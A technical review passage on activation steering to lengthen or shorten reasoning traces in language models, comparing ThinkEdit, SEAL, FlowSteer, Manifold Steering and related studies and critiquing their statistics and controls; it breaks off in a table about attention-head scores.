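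As a control, they set the strength to −4 or +4 at each token by a coin flip on the 7B model, so the average push was zero. Responses still grew by 13% on MATH-500, 17% on AIME 2024 and 15% on GPQA-Diamond, more than half the growth that a constant −4 produced. One explanation is that slow and fast pushes don't cancel, because a doubt that the model writes down stays in the trace and the model then has to address it. Another is that disturbing the activations in any direction lengthens traces. Steering with random vectors of the same size would distinguish the two explanations, but neither this study nor Sun and colleagues' steering tests included that control.

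### Steering with difficulty vectors

Sheng and colleagues steered models by adding the average of their four difficulty vectors at every layer and token position, with strengths from −0.2 to +0.2 in steps of 0.05. On mathematics, negative strengths shortened the Qwen models' reasoning traces and positive strengths lengthened them, while the final answers stayed about the same length.

They interpret this as causal evidence that the model plans its reasoning length in advance. But steering at every token of the trace does not isolate a plan, because it would work just as well if the model had no plan and decided at each step whether to continue. If the activations at the opening tag held a planned length, steering only at that position should change how long the model reasons.

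Moderate positive steering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 1.25 to 5.83 points, depending on the model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each model answered every problem eight times, so those gains are 3 to 14 extra correct answers out of 240. The standard error of the difference between two settings is around three or four points. The gains were 0.13 to 0.62 points on MATH-500 and 0 to 0.83 points on a set of olympiad problems.

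None of the 15 comparisons showed a loss. That would be impressive if the researchers had fixed the steering strength beforehand, but if they reported the best of the four positive strengths, chance alone would produce small gains in most cases.

The results outside mathematics are less consistent. On GPQA-Diamond, positive steering shortened the 14B model's traces instead of lengthening them, from 6,366 tokens to 5,137 at the strongest setting, with accuracy roughly unchanged. Positive steering also shortened the model's traces when it generated code, but lengthened them as expected when it predicted the output of a given program. For this model, the direction that separates hard from easy mathematics problems is therefore not a general length control.

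Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy. On the program-output questions, the strongest negative steering cut the 1.5B model's traces from 4,682 tokens to 1,972 and raised its accuracy from 8.7% to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues explain that this model tends to stop following the instructions or hit the token limit when it writes at great length. This may also be why longer reasoning lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy in Sun and colleagues' GSM8K test. In the distilled 32B model, accuracy instead rose from 79.5% to 93.6% as traces grew from 1,202 to 2,917 tokens, then dropped to 86.0% at the strongest setting.

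Strong negative steering seems to damage the models. At −0.2, the distilled 32B model's traces on GPQA-Diamond fell from 5,881 tokens to 266, and its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. The 14B model scored 15.4% and the 7B model 5.7%. Blind guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, and a model that only reasoned too briefly should do no worse than that. Scores this low suggest that many of the outputs contained no usable answer.

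Wang and colleagues describe a related artefact from steering Gemma-2-9B towards unsafe replies. The share of attacks the model resisted first fell, then returned to 100% at extreme steering strengths, where its text was repetitive and harmless only because it was nonsense. Token counts can be misread in the same way, so the extreme ends of a steering curve are the least informative.

Steering seems to have side effects at mild settings too. The 8B Llama model was so sensitive that Sheng and colleagues used strengths of only −0.02 to +0.02. At −0.02, its traces on AIME 2024 shrank by 6%, but its accuracy dropped from 39.0% to 26.7%. Lin and colleagues' vector shortened the 7B Qwen model's responses on the same contest by 12% and lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points. The models differ and the contest is small, but a 6% cut in length is unlikely to have removed a third of the correct answers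 by itself.

### Does the push act through the closing think tag?

A vector that changes reasoning length must eventually change the chance that the model samples the end-of-thinking token. Sheng and colleagues measured that token's logit in their 1.5B and 7B models. Negative steering raised the logit and positive steering lowered it, and the change was much larger than for randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole output.

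The vector might directly bias the model for or against stopping, as if it added a constant to the closing tag's logit at every token. Or it might change what the model writes, for instance by adding another check of the answer, which makes the closing tag less likely because the model has more to do. Sheng and colleagues favour something closer to the second explanation and describe the change in the logit as a result of planning, not its cause.

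Their main argument rests on an experiment in which they multiplied the closing tag's logit by a constant and left the activations alone. Multiplying by 0.8 lengthened the 14B model's average trace on MATH-500 from 3,149 to 15,914 tokens, close to the 16,384 limit, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Multiplying by 2 changed little in four of the five models, but in the 7B model it cut the trace from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, lengthened the final answer from 386 tokens to 5,795, and reduced accuracy from 92% to 56%. Since none of this resembles the smooth effect of steering, they conclude that steering cannot work only through the closing tag's logit.

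Multiplying the logit for stopping is a poor imitation of what steering does to it. If the logit is 30 at the point where the model would normally stop, multiplying by 0.8 subtracts 6 and cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of about 400. If it is −5 in the middle of the trace, the same multiplication adds 1 and makes stopping *more* likely. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters what the multiplication does. The experiment shows that multiplying this logit is a bad way to control length, but it is weak evidence about whether steering acts through the logit.

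A fair test would measure the average amount steering adds to the closing tag's logit, then add only that amount to an unsteered model. If trace length changed as much as it does under steering, the direct bias would be enough to explain the effect. The reverse test would steer the model as usual but hold the closing tag's logit at the value the unsteered model would give it. Any remaining change in length would have to come from what the model writes.

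Sheng and colleagues also report changes in the logits of words associated with reflection, and argue from these that control of length is not superficial. At a steering strength of −0.2, "Alright" changed by −0.20, "Hmm" by −0.0001 and "Wait" by −0.000000007. The last two are far too small to matter as changes in logits. The figures look more like changes in probability at the start of the trace, where "Alright" is a common first word and "Wait" hardly ever occurs. If so, the result fits well with Lin and colleagues' finding about opening words, since negative steering makes the model less likely to open in the style that leads to long traces.

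Lin and colleagues' other results also favour an effect through writing style. They built their vector from the first part of each trace because they worried that activations near the end would carry a signal to stop. The vector from the end of the trace changed length the least of the three. Steering also beat cutting traces off at the same length by 8 to 11 points, which would be surprising if it only made the model stop earlier. However, a bias on the closing tag would probably choose better moments to stop than a fixed token limit does.

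### Shorter traces at no cost in accuracy

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, report much shorter reasoning without the loss of accuracy that Sun and colleagues found. For each of 50 problems, they paired the model's own verbose reasoning with a concise version by GPT-4o, which they told to use mostly mathematics and little English. Their steering vector is the average difference between the two versions' final-token activations at one layer. They add it at that layer for every token the model generates.

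On MATH-500, reasoning shrank by 61% in the distilled 7B Qwen model (from 3,984 tokens to 1,543), by 34% in the 8B Llama model and by 51% in QwQ-32B. On GSM8K, the reductions for the same three models were 50%, 67% and 46%. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the unsteered model in all six cases. If each MATH-500 score comes from one answer per problem, its standard error is about 1.4 points, so a loss of two or three points could go undetected in any one score, but there is no sign of a collapse in accuracy.

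By contrast, the strongest setting of Lin and colleagues' thinking-speed control shortened responses by 59% and lowered the score by 11.8 points on the same 7B model and benchmark. The two groups sampled differently and started from different baselines, so the comparison is rough. Still, what the model leaves out probably matters more than how much. GPT-4o's concise versions keep the equations and drop the commentary, while the short traces in Sun and colleagues' dance-class example do the opposite.

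The endpoints also differ, since the 7B model still averaged 536 tokens per GSM8K problem after compression, over five times the limit for ThinkEdit's short set. Some of the savings may have been easy to achieve, because Azizi and colleagues attribute much of the original length to responses that exceeded their token budget or kept switching between approaches.

Prompting can shorten reasoning by a similar amount without access to activations. A prompt that asked for drafts of at most five words per step reduced the 7B model to 550 tokens on GSM8K, almost the same as steering, with 87.9% accuracy compared with 88.6% for steering. Steering had a clearer lead on MATH-500, where it used 1,543 tokens and the prompt used 1,852.

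Azizi and colleagues choose the strength of the push by a rule that limits its effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They bound the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, at 0.001. This sounds as if it should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged, but the bound applies to each token separately. Suppose the closing tag has a constant probability $p$ and steering doubles it while scaling all other probabilities down equally. The divergence is

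$$p\ln\frac{p}{2p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-2p} \approx 0.31\,p$$

When $p$ is 1 in 4,000, which gives traces about as long as the 7B model's on MATH-500, this comes to 0.00008. Halving the expected length would therefore use less than a tenth of the allowance. Reasoning length is unusually easy to steer because the model has thousands of chances to stop during a trace.

### How few examples it takes

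Azizi and colleagues computed one vector from GSM8K and another from MATH-500, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The GSM8K vector shortened MATH-500 traces to 1,631 tokens, compared with 1,543 for the MATH-500 vector. The MATH-500 vector shortened GSM8K traces to 611 tokens, compared with 536 for the GSM8K vector. In both cases, accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with the benchmark's own vector. They infer that verbosity has largely the same direction across tasks. However, both vectors also reflect the difference between GPT-4o's writing and the model's own, which would be shared across tasks even if it had nothing to do with length.

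Wang and colleagues derived a steering direction from only one pair of reasoning traces, a long one and a short one for the same problem. They subtracted the activations of one from those of the other and added multiples of the difference while DeepSeek's 7B Qwen model solved GSM8K problems. Reasoning became longer or shorter depending on the multiplier. They used this method because their paper is mainly about steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, and none was publicly available for a reasoning model. In their worked example, the unsteered model wrote about 300 tokens of repeated solutions to a simple question, and steering lengthened or shortened this without changing the correct answer.

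A vector computed from the difference between two texts captures everything that distinguishes them, including their wording and incidental details of the particular solution. Such a crude vector can still change reasoning length, which is evidence that steering does not require a very precise direction. This fits with the discovery, in another setting, of over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce the same behaviour.

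Sheng et al., Lin et al., Azizi et al. and Wang et al. all steered the same 7B model. Measuring the angles between their four vectors would take little compute and would show whether they all found the same direction or different directions that change how much the model writes.

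## Is there one straight direction, and is it specific to length?

The directions that lengthen and shorten reasoning are probably not specific to length. Models often write long traces because they check results, backtrack or try a second method, and a vector that captures those behaviours changes trace length even if it was built without token counts. The evidence against a straight direction is weaker, because a constant push already achieves most of the token savings of methods that adapt the push to each activation.

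A toy model shows how a length direction could arise in a model that doesn't represent length at all. Suppose the model adds a vector $b$ to the residual stream whenever it is reflecting on earlier work, and reflection takes up a fraction $f_{\text{long}}$ of the tokens in long traces and $f_{\text{short}}$ in short ones. If the traces are otherwise alike, the difference in means is

$$v = (f_{\text{long}} - f_{\text{short}})\,b$$

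With fractions of 30% and 2%, $v = 0.28\,b$. Adding $v$ lengthens the model's traces by making it reflect more, even though nothing in the residual stream represents a number of tokens. If long traces also contain more backtracking and more worked examples, $v$ is a weighted sum of several vectors like $b$, one for each behavior.

Vectors of this kind seem to exist. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found separate directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and generating examples, and used them to increase or decrease each behaviour.

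### A reflection vector that shortens traces

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced SEAL, which steers along a contrast between kinds of reasoning step. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, list its settings. SEAL takes traces from 1,000 MATH training problems, splits them at blank lines and sorts the steps by keyword. Reflection steps check earlier work and contain words like "Wait", while transition steps switch to another approach with words like "Alternatively". The remaining steps count as execution. The steering vector is the difference between average activations at layer 20:

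$$s = \bar h_{\text{execution}} - \bar h_{\text{reflection and transition}}$$

While the model runs, SEAL adds $s$ to the layer-20 activation at every blank line.

SEAL sorts the steps without using trace length, but it still shortens reasoning. Huang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, and three later papers did the same: *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026), *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026), and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). All four groups tested DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen model on MATH-500.

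| Test | Token limit | Accuracy without and with SEAL | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 4,096 | 60.8%, 73.4% | −29% (in words) |
| Li and colleagues | 10,000 | 66.6%, 78.2% | −33% |
| Huang and colleagues | 16,384 | 76.4%, 77.8% | −22% |
| Hou and colleagues | probably above 16,800 | 82.1%, 82.4% | −23% |

(The last limit is an inference: one of Hou and colleagues' other models averaged 16,835 tokens on AIME 2025.)

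As the token limit rises, the cut in length stays fairly stable, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 12.6 points to 0.3. The two tests with large gains also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token and can get stuck in a loop. Li and colleagues report the average length of correct answers and of all answers, so the average for wrong answers can be calculated. Without steering, wrong answers averaged about 9,560 tokens under a limit of 10,000, so nearly all of them reached the limit.

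Those runaway traces also account for most of the shortening. Wrong answers contributed 3,193 tokens to the average length without steering and 1,628 with it, a drop of 1,565 out of a total reduction of 1,591. In this small model, SEAL mainly prevented traces that would never have ended. The 7B model had fewer such traces, and correct answers account for about 44% of its reduction.

Zhuang and colleagues also ran the small model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and SEAL raised accuracy from 18.2% to 42.6%. A score under such a tight limit mostly measures whether the model finishes.

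### The same length with less reflection

Length and reflection did not change together in one comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, as they should if they were the same thing inside the model. The researchers use the comparison to make a different point. With the 4,096-token limit, they tried SEAL and, separately, a prompt instruction to reflect less.

The two interventions shortened the text almost equally, from 1,547 words to 1,103 with SEAL and 1,116 with the prompt. But reflection keywords fell from 39.1 per response to 10.3 with SEAL and only to 24.3 with the prompt. Per thousand words, that is 25 without any intervention, 9 with SEAL and 22 with the prompt. SEAL changed the mix of words a great deal, whereas the prompt hardly changed it, roughly as one would expect from a pure length control.

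So a model can reach the same length with very different amounts of reflection, at least when reflection is measured by counting keywords. A length signal separate from reflection could therefore exist, but the same result shows that SEAL's vector isn't one.

The same measurement would be useful for vectors built from length. If ThinkEdit's direction controls only length, steering along it should leave the density of reflection keywords roughly unchanged. If the density changes as much as it does under SEAL, the direction is probably a reflection vector. Measuring the angle between the ThinkEdit and SEAL vectors in the same model would also help.

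### Most reflections happen by chance

Zhuang and colleagues' main finding is that the steps SEAL's keyword rules mark as reflection or transition usually don't recur when the model continues again from the same point. They took 541 of these steps, went back to the text just before each one, and let the model continue ten times for up to 128 tokens. For 292 of the steps (54%), none of the ten continuations contained a step marked this way. Only 36 steps (6.7%) recurred in at least eight of the ten. On average, steps recurred in 16.7% of continuations.

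They conclude that keyword matching mostly picks up steps with no genuine reflective signal. They model the activation at a marked step as

$$h = z\,\delta + \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the direction for reflection, $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ depends on the context and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging over all marked steps gives about $0.167\,\delta$. Averaging over the 36 stable ones gives about $0.9\,\delta$, a signal 5.4 times as strong.

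Filtering helped at the 1,024-token limit, where the vector from the 36 stable steps scored 49.6% and SEAL scored 42.6%. Vectors from 36 randomly chosen steps averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so using fewer steps does not by itself explain the gain. At the 4,096-token limit, with an additional projection that removes information about the question's subject, accuracy was 78.4% and responses averaged 1,008 words.

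It is less clear whether the filtered vector is a purer reflection vector. The researchers scaled both vectors to the same size and applied them with the same strength, so a purer one should suppress more reflection. The filtered vector left 10.7 reflection keywords per response, about the same as SEAL's 10.3. A linear probe separated marked steps from execution steps with 82% accuracy, but it used the activation at the first token of each step, which is often the keyword.

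A step that begins "Wait, let me check" is a reflection even if the model would rarely write it again. Repeated continuations show how often it would. If it rarely would, then whether the model reflects at that point was largely a matter of chance. To the extent that reflections make traces longer, a good part of the length is then determined as the model writes, and a plan at the opening think tag could at most fix how often the model tends to reflect.

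Hou and colleagues propose measuring how one step affects the length of the rest of the response. They define a step's progress in length as the expected number of tokens remaining before the step, minus the number remaining after it, minus the length of the step itself. A negative value means that the step made the whole response longer than expected. In their example, a step beginning "But wait, hold on" scores −620, which fits the idea that reflection lengthens traces.

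But the opening step, which only restates that there is a problem to solve, scores +1,322. Each score compares the average length of ten samples taken before the step with that of ten taken after it. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, the difference between these averages has a standard error of about 1,340, so none of the scores in the example is distinguishable from zero. With a few hundred samples per step, the same measure could show whether reflection lengthens traces more than a calculation of equal length does.

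### Does the direction work outside mathematics?

A vector that encodes length in general should work on any subject. Huang and colleagues offer one test, using a contrast that combines length with hesitation. They sampled five responses to each of 20,000 mathematics questions. Their redundant set contains questions for which all five responses reached 16,000 tokens without finishing and had more than 20 hesitation words. Their concise set contains questions for which all five used fewer than 1,000 tokens and no hesitation words.

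For the redundant questions, they cut a response at a hesitation word and recorded the activation at "wait". For the concise ones, they fed in only the question and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just after the opening think tag. The difference in means therefore points from the start of a trace to a "wait" deep inside one, so it mixes length with hesitation, token position and question difficulty.

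After the projection described below, removing part of this direction shortened responses by 12% to 27% on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond without much loss of accuracy. SEAL's default vector, which comes from MATH, also transfers to these benchmarks. In Hou and colleagues' tests on GPQA-Diamond, it shortened the 1.5B model's responses from 8,241 tokens to 6,620 and the 7B model's from 7,194 to 5,456, and accuracy rose slightly for both. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced token counts by 19% and 15% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 1.8 points, respectively.

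By contrast, the effect of Sheng and colleagues' difficulty vector reversed on science questions in the 14B model. One explanation is that writing habits are what transfer between subjects. Models write "wait" and start again in chemistry and programming much as they do in algebra, but the features that make an algebra problem hard may not exist in those subjects.

Even when token savings carry over to new tasks, accuracy may not. Cai and colleagues tested a range of steering methods on several kinds of task and found that gains in reasoning performance on problems like those used to build the vectors did not consistently carry over to other problems. On instruction following, plain prompting beat every steering method they tried in all three models.

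### Manifold Steering still uses one direction

Huang and colleagues' method, Manifold Steering, replaces one straight direction with another, although its name suggests a curved path through activation space. They start with a partial ablation, which subtracts from each activation $\alpha$ times its component along the unit vector $r$. They apply it at every layer and token, using one vector taken from the last layer or close to it. On MATH-500, increasing $\alpha$ first shortened the 7B model's responses, then stopped helping. When $\alpha$ went above 1.5, responses grew back almost to their original length, at least partly because the model was breaking down. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, for example, it wrote a 1 followed by an endless string of zeros.

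The researchers blame noise in $r$. To remove it, they run principal component analysis on 1,000 activations, 500 from each set, and find that the top 10 components hold over 70% of the variance. They project $r$ onto the space that these components span and rescale it to length 1:

$$r_P = \frac{UU^{\top} r}{\lVert UU^{\top} r\rVert}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the top components. The edit itself stays the same, with $r_P$ in place of $r$. The "manifold" is a flat subspace, and the method still assumes that one direction is enough.

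The projected direction worked much better. Token counts kept falling as $\alpha$ rose and were down 77% at $\alpha=0.5$, but by then accuracy was falling too. At $\alpha=0.3$, the 7B model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and scored 88.4%, compared with 88.2% without steering. On GSM8K, the reduction in tokens ranged from 41% for the 14B model to 71% for the 1.5B model, with accuracy unchanged or slightly higher.

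However, noise may not be the explanation. In the paper's formula, the expected squared error outside the subspace is the variance there divided by the number of examples in each set, summed over the two sets. With 100 examples per set and 30% of the variance outside the subspace, the expected squared error is 0.6% of the total variance. If the gap between the two averages accounts for even a tenth of the variance, its squared size is 40% of the total, and an error of 0.6% would tilt the direction by only about 7 degrees.

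The rebound may also have a simpler cause. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the edit reverses the component's sign, giving activations values they may never ordinarily take. One edit leaves $(1-\alpha)$ times the original component, so $\alpha=1$ removes it and $\alpha=1.5$ leaves it at half its size with the opposite sign. Because the edit repeats at every layer, even $\alpha=0.3$ is strong, leaving only 3% of the original component after ten layers.

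### A push that depends on the activation

Li and colleagues go further with FlowSteer, which learns a different shift for each activation. They keep SEAL's training data, layer and blank-line positions and replace only the constant vector, so theirs is the cleanest comparison between straight and non-straight steering of reasoning length.

The technique, flow matching, comes from image generation. It pairs an activation $x_0$ from a reflection or transition step with an activation $x_1$ from an execution step and draws a straight line between them. The point at time $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, which moves with velocity $x_1-x_0$. A small network learns from many pairs to predict this velocity given only $x_t$ and $t$. Where lines from different pairs cross, the best prediction is an average of their velocities, so the learned paths generally bend.

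At run time, the method starts from the model's current activation and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$. A perfectly trained network would turn the distribution of reflective activations into the distribution of execution activations, matching its spread and shape as well as its average, whereas adding a constant vector changes only the average.

FlowSteer matches the target distribution far better than SEAL. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, SEAL reduced the gap by 32% in the 1.5B model and 10% in the 7B model, while FlowSteer reduced it by 83% and 82%.

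The two methods are much closer in token savings. On MATH-500, SEAL shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 33% and FlowSteer by 39%. For the 7B model, they shortened responses by 22% and 24%, with identical accuracy. If harm and inefficiency came mainly from landing outside the target distribution, such a large improvement in matching it should have made more difference.

FlowSteer's average score across four mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench was 1.5 points higher than SEAL's with the 1.5B model, 1.4 higher with the 7B model and 4.7 higher with QwQ-32B. It also used 3% to 9% fewer tokens. Each result is from a single run, and the researchers chose the best steering strength for both methods. Much of FlowSteer's advantage with QwQ comes from solving five more problems on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, QwQ scored 1.8 points lower with FlowSteer than with SEAL.

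The non-linear network may not even be what produces the advantage. Li and colleagues found that some activations barely moved under the learned velocity, so they added a guidance term that pushes towards the execution distribution and away from the reflective one:

$$g(x) = \Sigma_1^{-1}(\mu_1 - x) - \Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu_0 - x)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and variances of the execution activations, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those of the reflective activations. If the variances are equal, $x$ cancels and $g$ becomes $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, a constant direction. This direction is the difference in means with noisy dimensions scaled down.

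Without guidance, the 1.5B model averaged 52.3% accuracy and 5,615 tokens over the five benchmarks, worse than SEAL's 56.5% and 5,341. Most of the accuracy gap comes from AIME, and on the other four benchmarks the two tie at about 62%. So in this model, the learned flow shows an advantage over a constant vector only when a nearly linear term is added.

### When verbose steps lie on every side

Hou and colleagues present a geometry that a single direction would not adequately describe. They gave the 1.5B model 300 MATH questions together with the correct answers, asked for concise solutions, and kept only the text after the closing think tag. They compared activations at blank lines in these solutions with those in ordinary responses. In a two-dimensional plot, the concise steps form a compact cluster and the ordinary ones spread out around it.

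In a one-dimensional example of this difficulty, concise steps sit at 0 and verbose steps are split evenly between −2 and +2, so the difference in means is zero. Adding 2 would move half of the verbose steps to 0, where the concise steps are, and the other half to 4.

Their method therefore draws a boundary. It reduces each activation to between 10 and 16 principal components, sorts the ordinary steps into 8 clusters, and finds a flat surface that separates each cluster from the concise steps. The 8 surfaces together enclose a region. When an activation at a blank line falls outside that region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside and leaves its remaining components unchanged. It does not move activations that are already inside.

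On MATH-500, this method used 7% to 15% fewer tokens than SEAL in four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher. Any one of those accuracy differences could be chance, but accuracy was higher in all four models. With 4 or fewer clusters the savings were slight, which suggests that verbose steps lie in several directions. However, fewer surfaces also make a looser region that corrects fewer activations, so the savings could have been slight because there was less steering.

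A trace's length had a moderate rank correlation (0.50) with its average distance from the region. Incorrect traces also lie further from the region, so difficulty could produce much of this correlation. The concise cluster may also partly reflect the style of final answers, because all of its text comes after the closing tag. SEAL's constant vector shortened responses in the same experiments, so the verbose steps cannot be spread evenly around the concise ones.

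Three alternatives to a plain constant vector now have results for the same model and benchmark, the 7B model on MATH-500:

| Alternative | Unsteered | SEAL | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected direction (Huang and colleagues) | 88.2%, 3,824 tokens | 87.8%, 2,651 tokens | 88.4%, 2,239 tokens |
| Learned flow (Li and colleagues) | 87.0%, 3,341 tokens | 90.2%, 2,613 tokens | 90.2%, 2,549 tokens |
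| Bounded region (Hou and colleagues) | 91.6%, 3,647 tokens | 90.6%, 2,838 tokens | 92.2%, 2,599 tokens |

The projected direction, which is itself a straight line, gives the largest saving over SEAL. But it also acts at every token and layer, while SEAL acts only at blank lines in one layer, so we can't attribute all of the saving to the projection.

### Why a strong push might break the model

The usual geometric explanation is that a model's activations stay near a curved, low-dimensional surface, and that later layers only know how to process points close to it. A push in a straight line eventually leaves the surface. On a sphere of radius $R$, moving a distance $s$ along a tangent ends at a distance

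$$\sqrt{R^2+s^2}-R \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

from the surface, where the approximation holds when $s$ is small compared with $R$. With $R=100$, a push of 5 misses by 0.12 and a push of 20 by 2. Four times the push gives about sixteen times the error, so mild steering would look harmless and strong steering would fail.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a similar pattern for personality traits and other concepts in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used pairs of opposite answers to separate how much the model favours the target concept from how likely it is to write either valid answer. As steering strength grew from zero, preference for the concept rose almost linearly, then levelled off. The likelihood of a valid answer was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

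The model for both curves includes a factor that decays as the activation moves away from the surface, and the fits explain over 95% of the variance in most cases. These fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for the geometry meant to explain it, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and would fit many smooth curves that closely, whatever caused the decline.

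Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to measure curvature directly in *Curveball Steering*. They train networks to compress activations to a few numbers and reconstruct them, then compare the shortest path between two points along the reconstructed surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance was often well above 1 for concepts such as power-seeking, and on this basis the researchers reject linear geometry.

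The ratio as defined in the paper, though, divides a path length in activation space by a distance between compressed codes. If the network reconstructs activations by multiplying the codes by 3, the surface is flat and the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't establish curvature unless the two scales match.

Raval and colleagues also compared straight and curved steering on artificial data, where they could set the curvature. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions and steered points from one class to the other. The curved method followed the surface better, and it was consistently better at reaching the target when the radius was below about 1.25. The strongest pushes, at 20, were many times the sphere's radius. The test also favours the curved method because it fits the data with polynomials of degree 2 or 3, and a sphere is exactly a surface of degree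 2.

Neither of these studies tested reasoning length. The closest evidence on length is that Huang and colleagues' token counts rebounded and that Sheng and colleagues found scores below blind guessing after strong steering.

Layer normalisation could cause the same damage without any curvature. Normalisation keeps the stream at a roughly fixed size, so a large push shrinks everything else. For example, adding a push of size 30 at right angles to an activation of size 10 gives a sum of size 31.6. Rescaling that sum to 10 leaves the original activation at 32% of its former strength. If normalisation is the cause, random pushes of the same size should do about as much harm as pushes along the length direction, whereas if curvature is the cause, the harm should depend much more on the direction of the push.

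### What a straight direction is still good for

Even if the surface is curved, a straight direction can describe it well locally. In the sphere formula, the error grows with the square of the push, while the intended effect grows in proportion to the push, so the effect is larger than the error when the push is small enough. This predicts the near-linear range that Xu and colleagues found around zero.

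A local approximation can also support causal claims about small pushes near the model's ordinary activations. Curvature rules out extrapolating from those claims, because a push ten times as large need not have ten times the effect, and the best direction at one activation may differ from the best at another.

Steering along a straight direction may also fail in some cases because the wrong direction was chosen. In Xu and colleagues' test of a personality trait on Gemma-2-9B, a difference-in-means vector raised accuracy from 50% to only 53%, while trained vectors of the same form, added in the same way, reached 97% to 99%. A poor result from a difference in means is therefore weak evidence that no straight direction would work.

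## Which attention heads push reasoning to be short or long?

Sun and colleagues found that a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, write much more strongly toward the short end of the length direction than the rest. They call these short-reasoning heads and describe them as driving short reasoning. But they measured what each head writes during short traces without comparing it with what the same head writes during long ones, so their measurement doesn't show that these heads drive short reasoning.

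### How ThinkEdit scores a head

At token $t$ of trace $i$, a head adds to the residual stream the information it has gathered, a vector $a_h$ of 128 numbers in all the models that Sun and colleagues edited, multiplied by its output projection $W_h$:

$$c_h(i,t) = a_h(i,t)\,W_h$$

The researchers average this output over the short set $S$ just as they average activations for the length direction:

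$$\bar c_{h,\text{short}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_h(i,t)$$

The head's score is the amount of this average that lies along the negative of the unit length direction, taken just after the attention heads of the same layer $\ell$:

$$s_h = \bar c_{h,\text{short}}\cdot(-\hat v_\ell)$$

In two dimensions, let the length direction be $\hat v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and let a head's average output be $(-3,\,1)$. The dot product is $-1.8+0.8=-1.0$, so the score is 1.0, and the head writes toward short reasoning. But its output has size 3.2, and most of that is perpendicular to the length direction. A second head that writes $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, a vector of size 1 pointing exactly toward short reasoning, gets the same score. The score depends on the size of a head's output as well as its direction, so a head can rank high just because it writes large vectors.

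### A few heads in the middle layers

Only a few heads have high scores, and these cluster in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues connect this with their steering results, where changing a single middle layer had the largest effect.

They then mark a fixed share of the highest-scoring heads for editing. An early version of the paper used 2%, the published version uses about 4%, and the appendix also tests 8%. The models' public configurations turn these shares into numbers of heads:

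| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28 × 12 | 336 | 7 | 13 | 27 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 41 | 82 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 48 × 40 | 1,920 | 38 | 77 | 154 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 64 × 40 | 2,560 | 51 | 102 | 205 |

In the 8B model, the output projections of 41 heads hold about 21 million weights, or 0.27% of the total. This is close to the 0.2% in the published abstract. The project page gives 0.1%, the early version's figure for 2% of heads.

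The figure of about 4% of heads comes from the chosen cut-off, which would select that share whether or not any heads stood out. The evidence that short-reasoning heads are rare is the heatmap, which Sun and colleagues don't compare with a heatmap for any other direction. They could, for example, take traces of equal length on two different topics, compute the difference in means, and score every head against that direction. If a few middle-layer heads stood out there too, the pattern wouldn't be evidence about length in particular.

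The cluster of high scores in the middle layers is more credible because a raw score should favour late layers, where heads tend to write larger vectors. In most transformers the residual stream also grows with depth, and layer normalisation divides by its size, so equal scores in different layers don't mean equal influence. A score of 1.0 is 5% of a stream of size 20 but only 0.5% of a stream of size 200.

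### A constant output can look like a push

The length direction is a difference between long and short traces, and each component's share of it is a difference too. The residual stream is a sum, so

$$v_\ell = \sum_c \left(\bar c_{\text{long}} - \bar c_{\text{short}}\right)$$

where $c$ runs over the token embedding, every head and every MLP layer up to that point. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat v_\ell$ splits the size of $v_\ell$ exactly among the components. The share of head $h$ is

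$$d_h = \left(\bar c_{h,\text{long}} - \bar c_{h,\text{short}}\right)\cdot\hat v_\ell = s_h + \bar c_{h,\text{long}}\cdot\hat v_\ell$$

ThinkEdit's score is the first term on the right and leaves out the second. Three hypothetical heads, with $\hat v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ as before, show how much this can matter:

| Head | Average on short traces | Average on long traces | ThinkEdit score $s_h$ | Share of the difference $d_h$ |
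|---|---|---|---|---|
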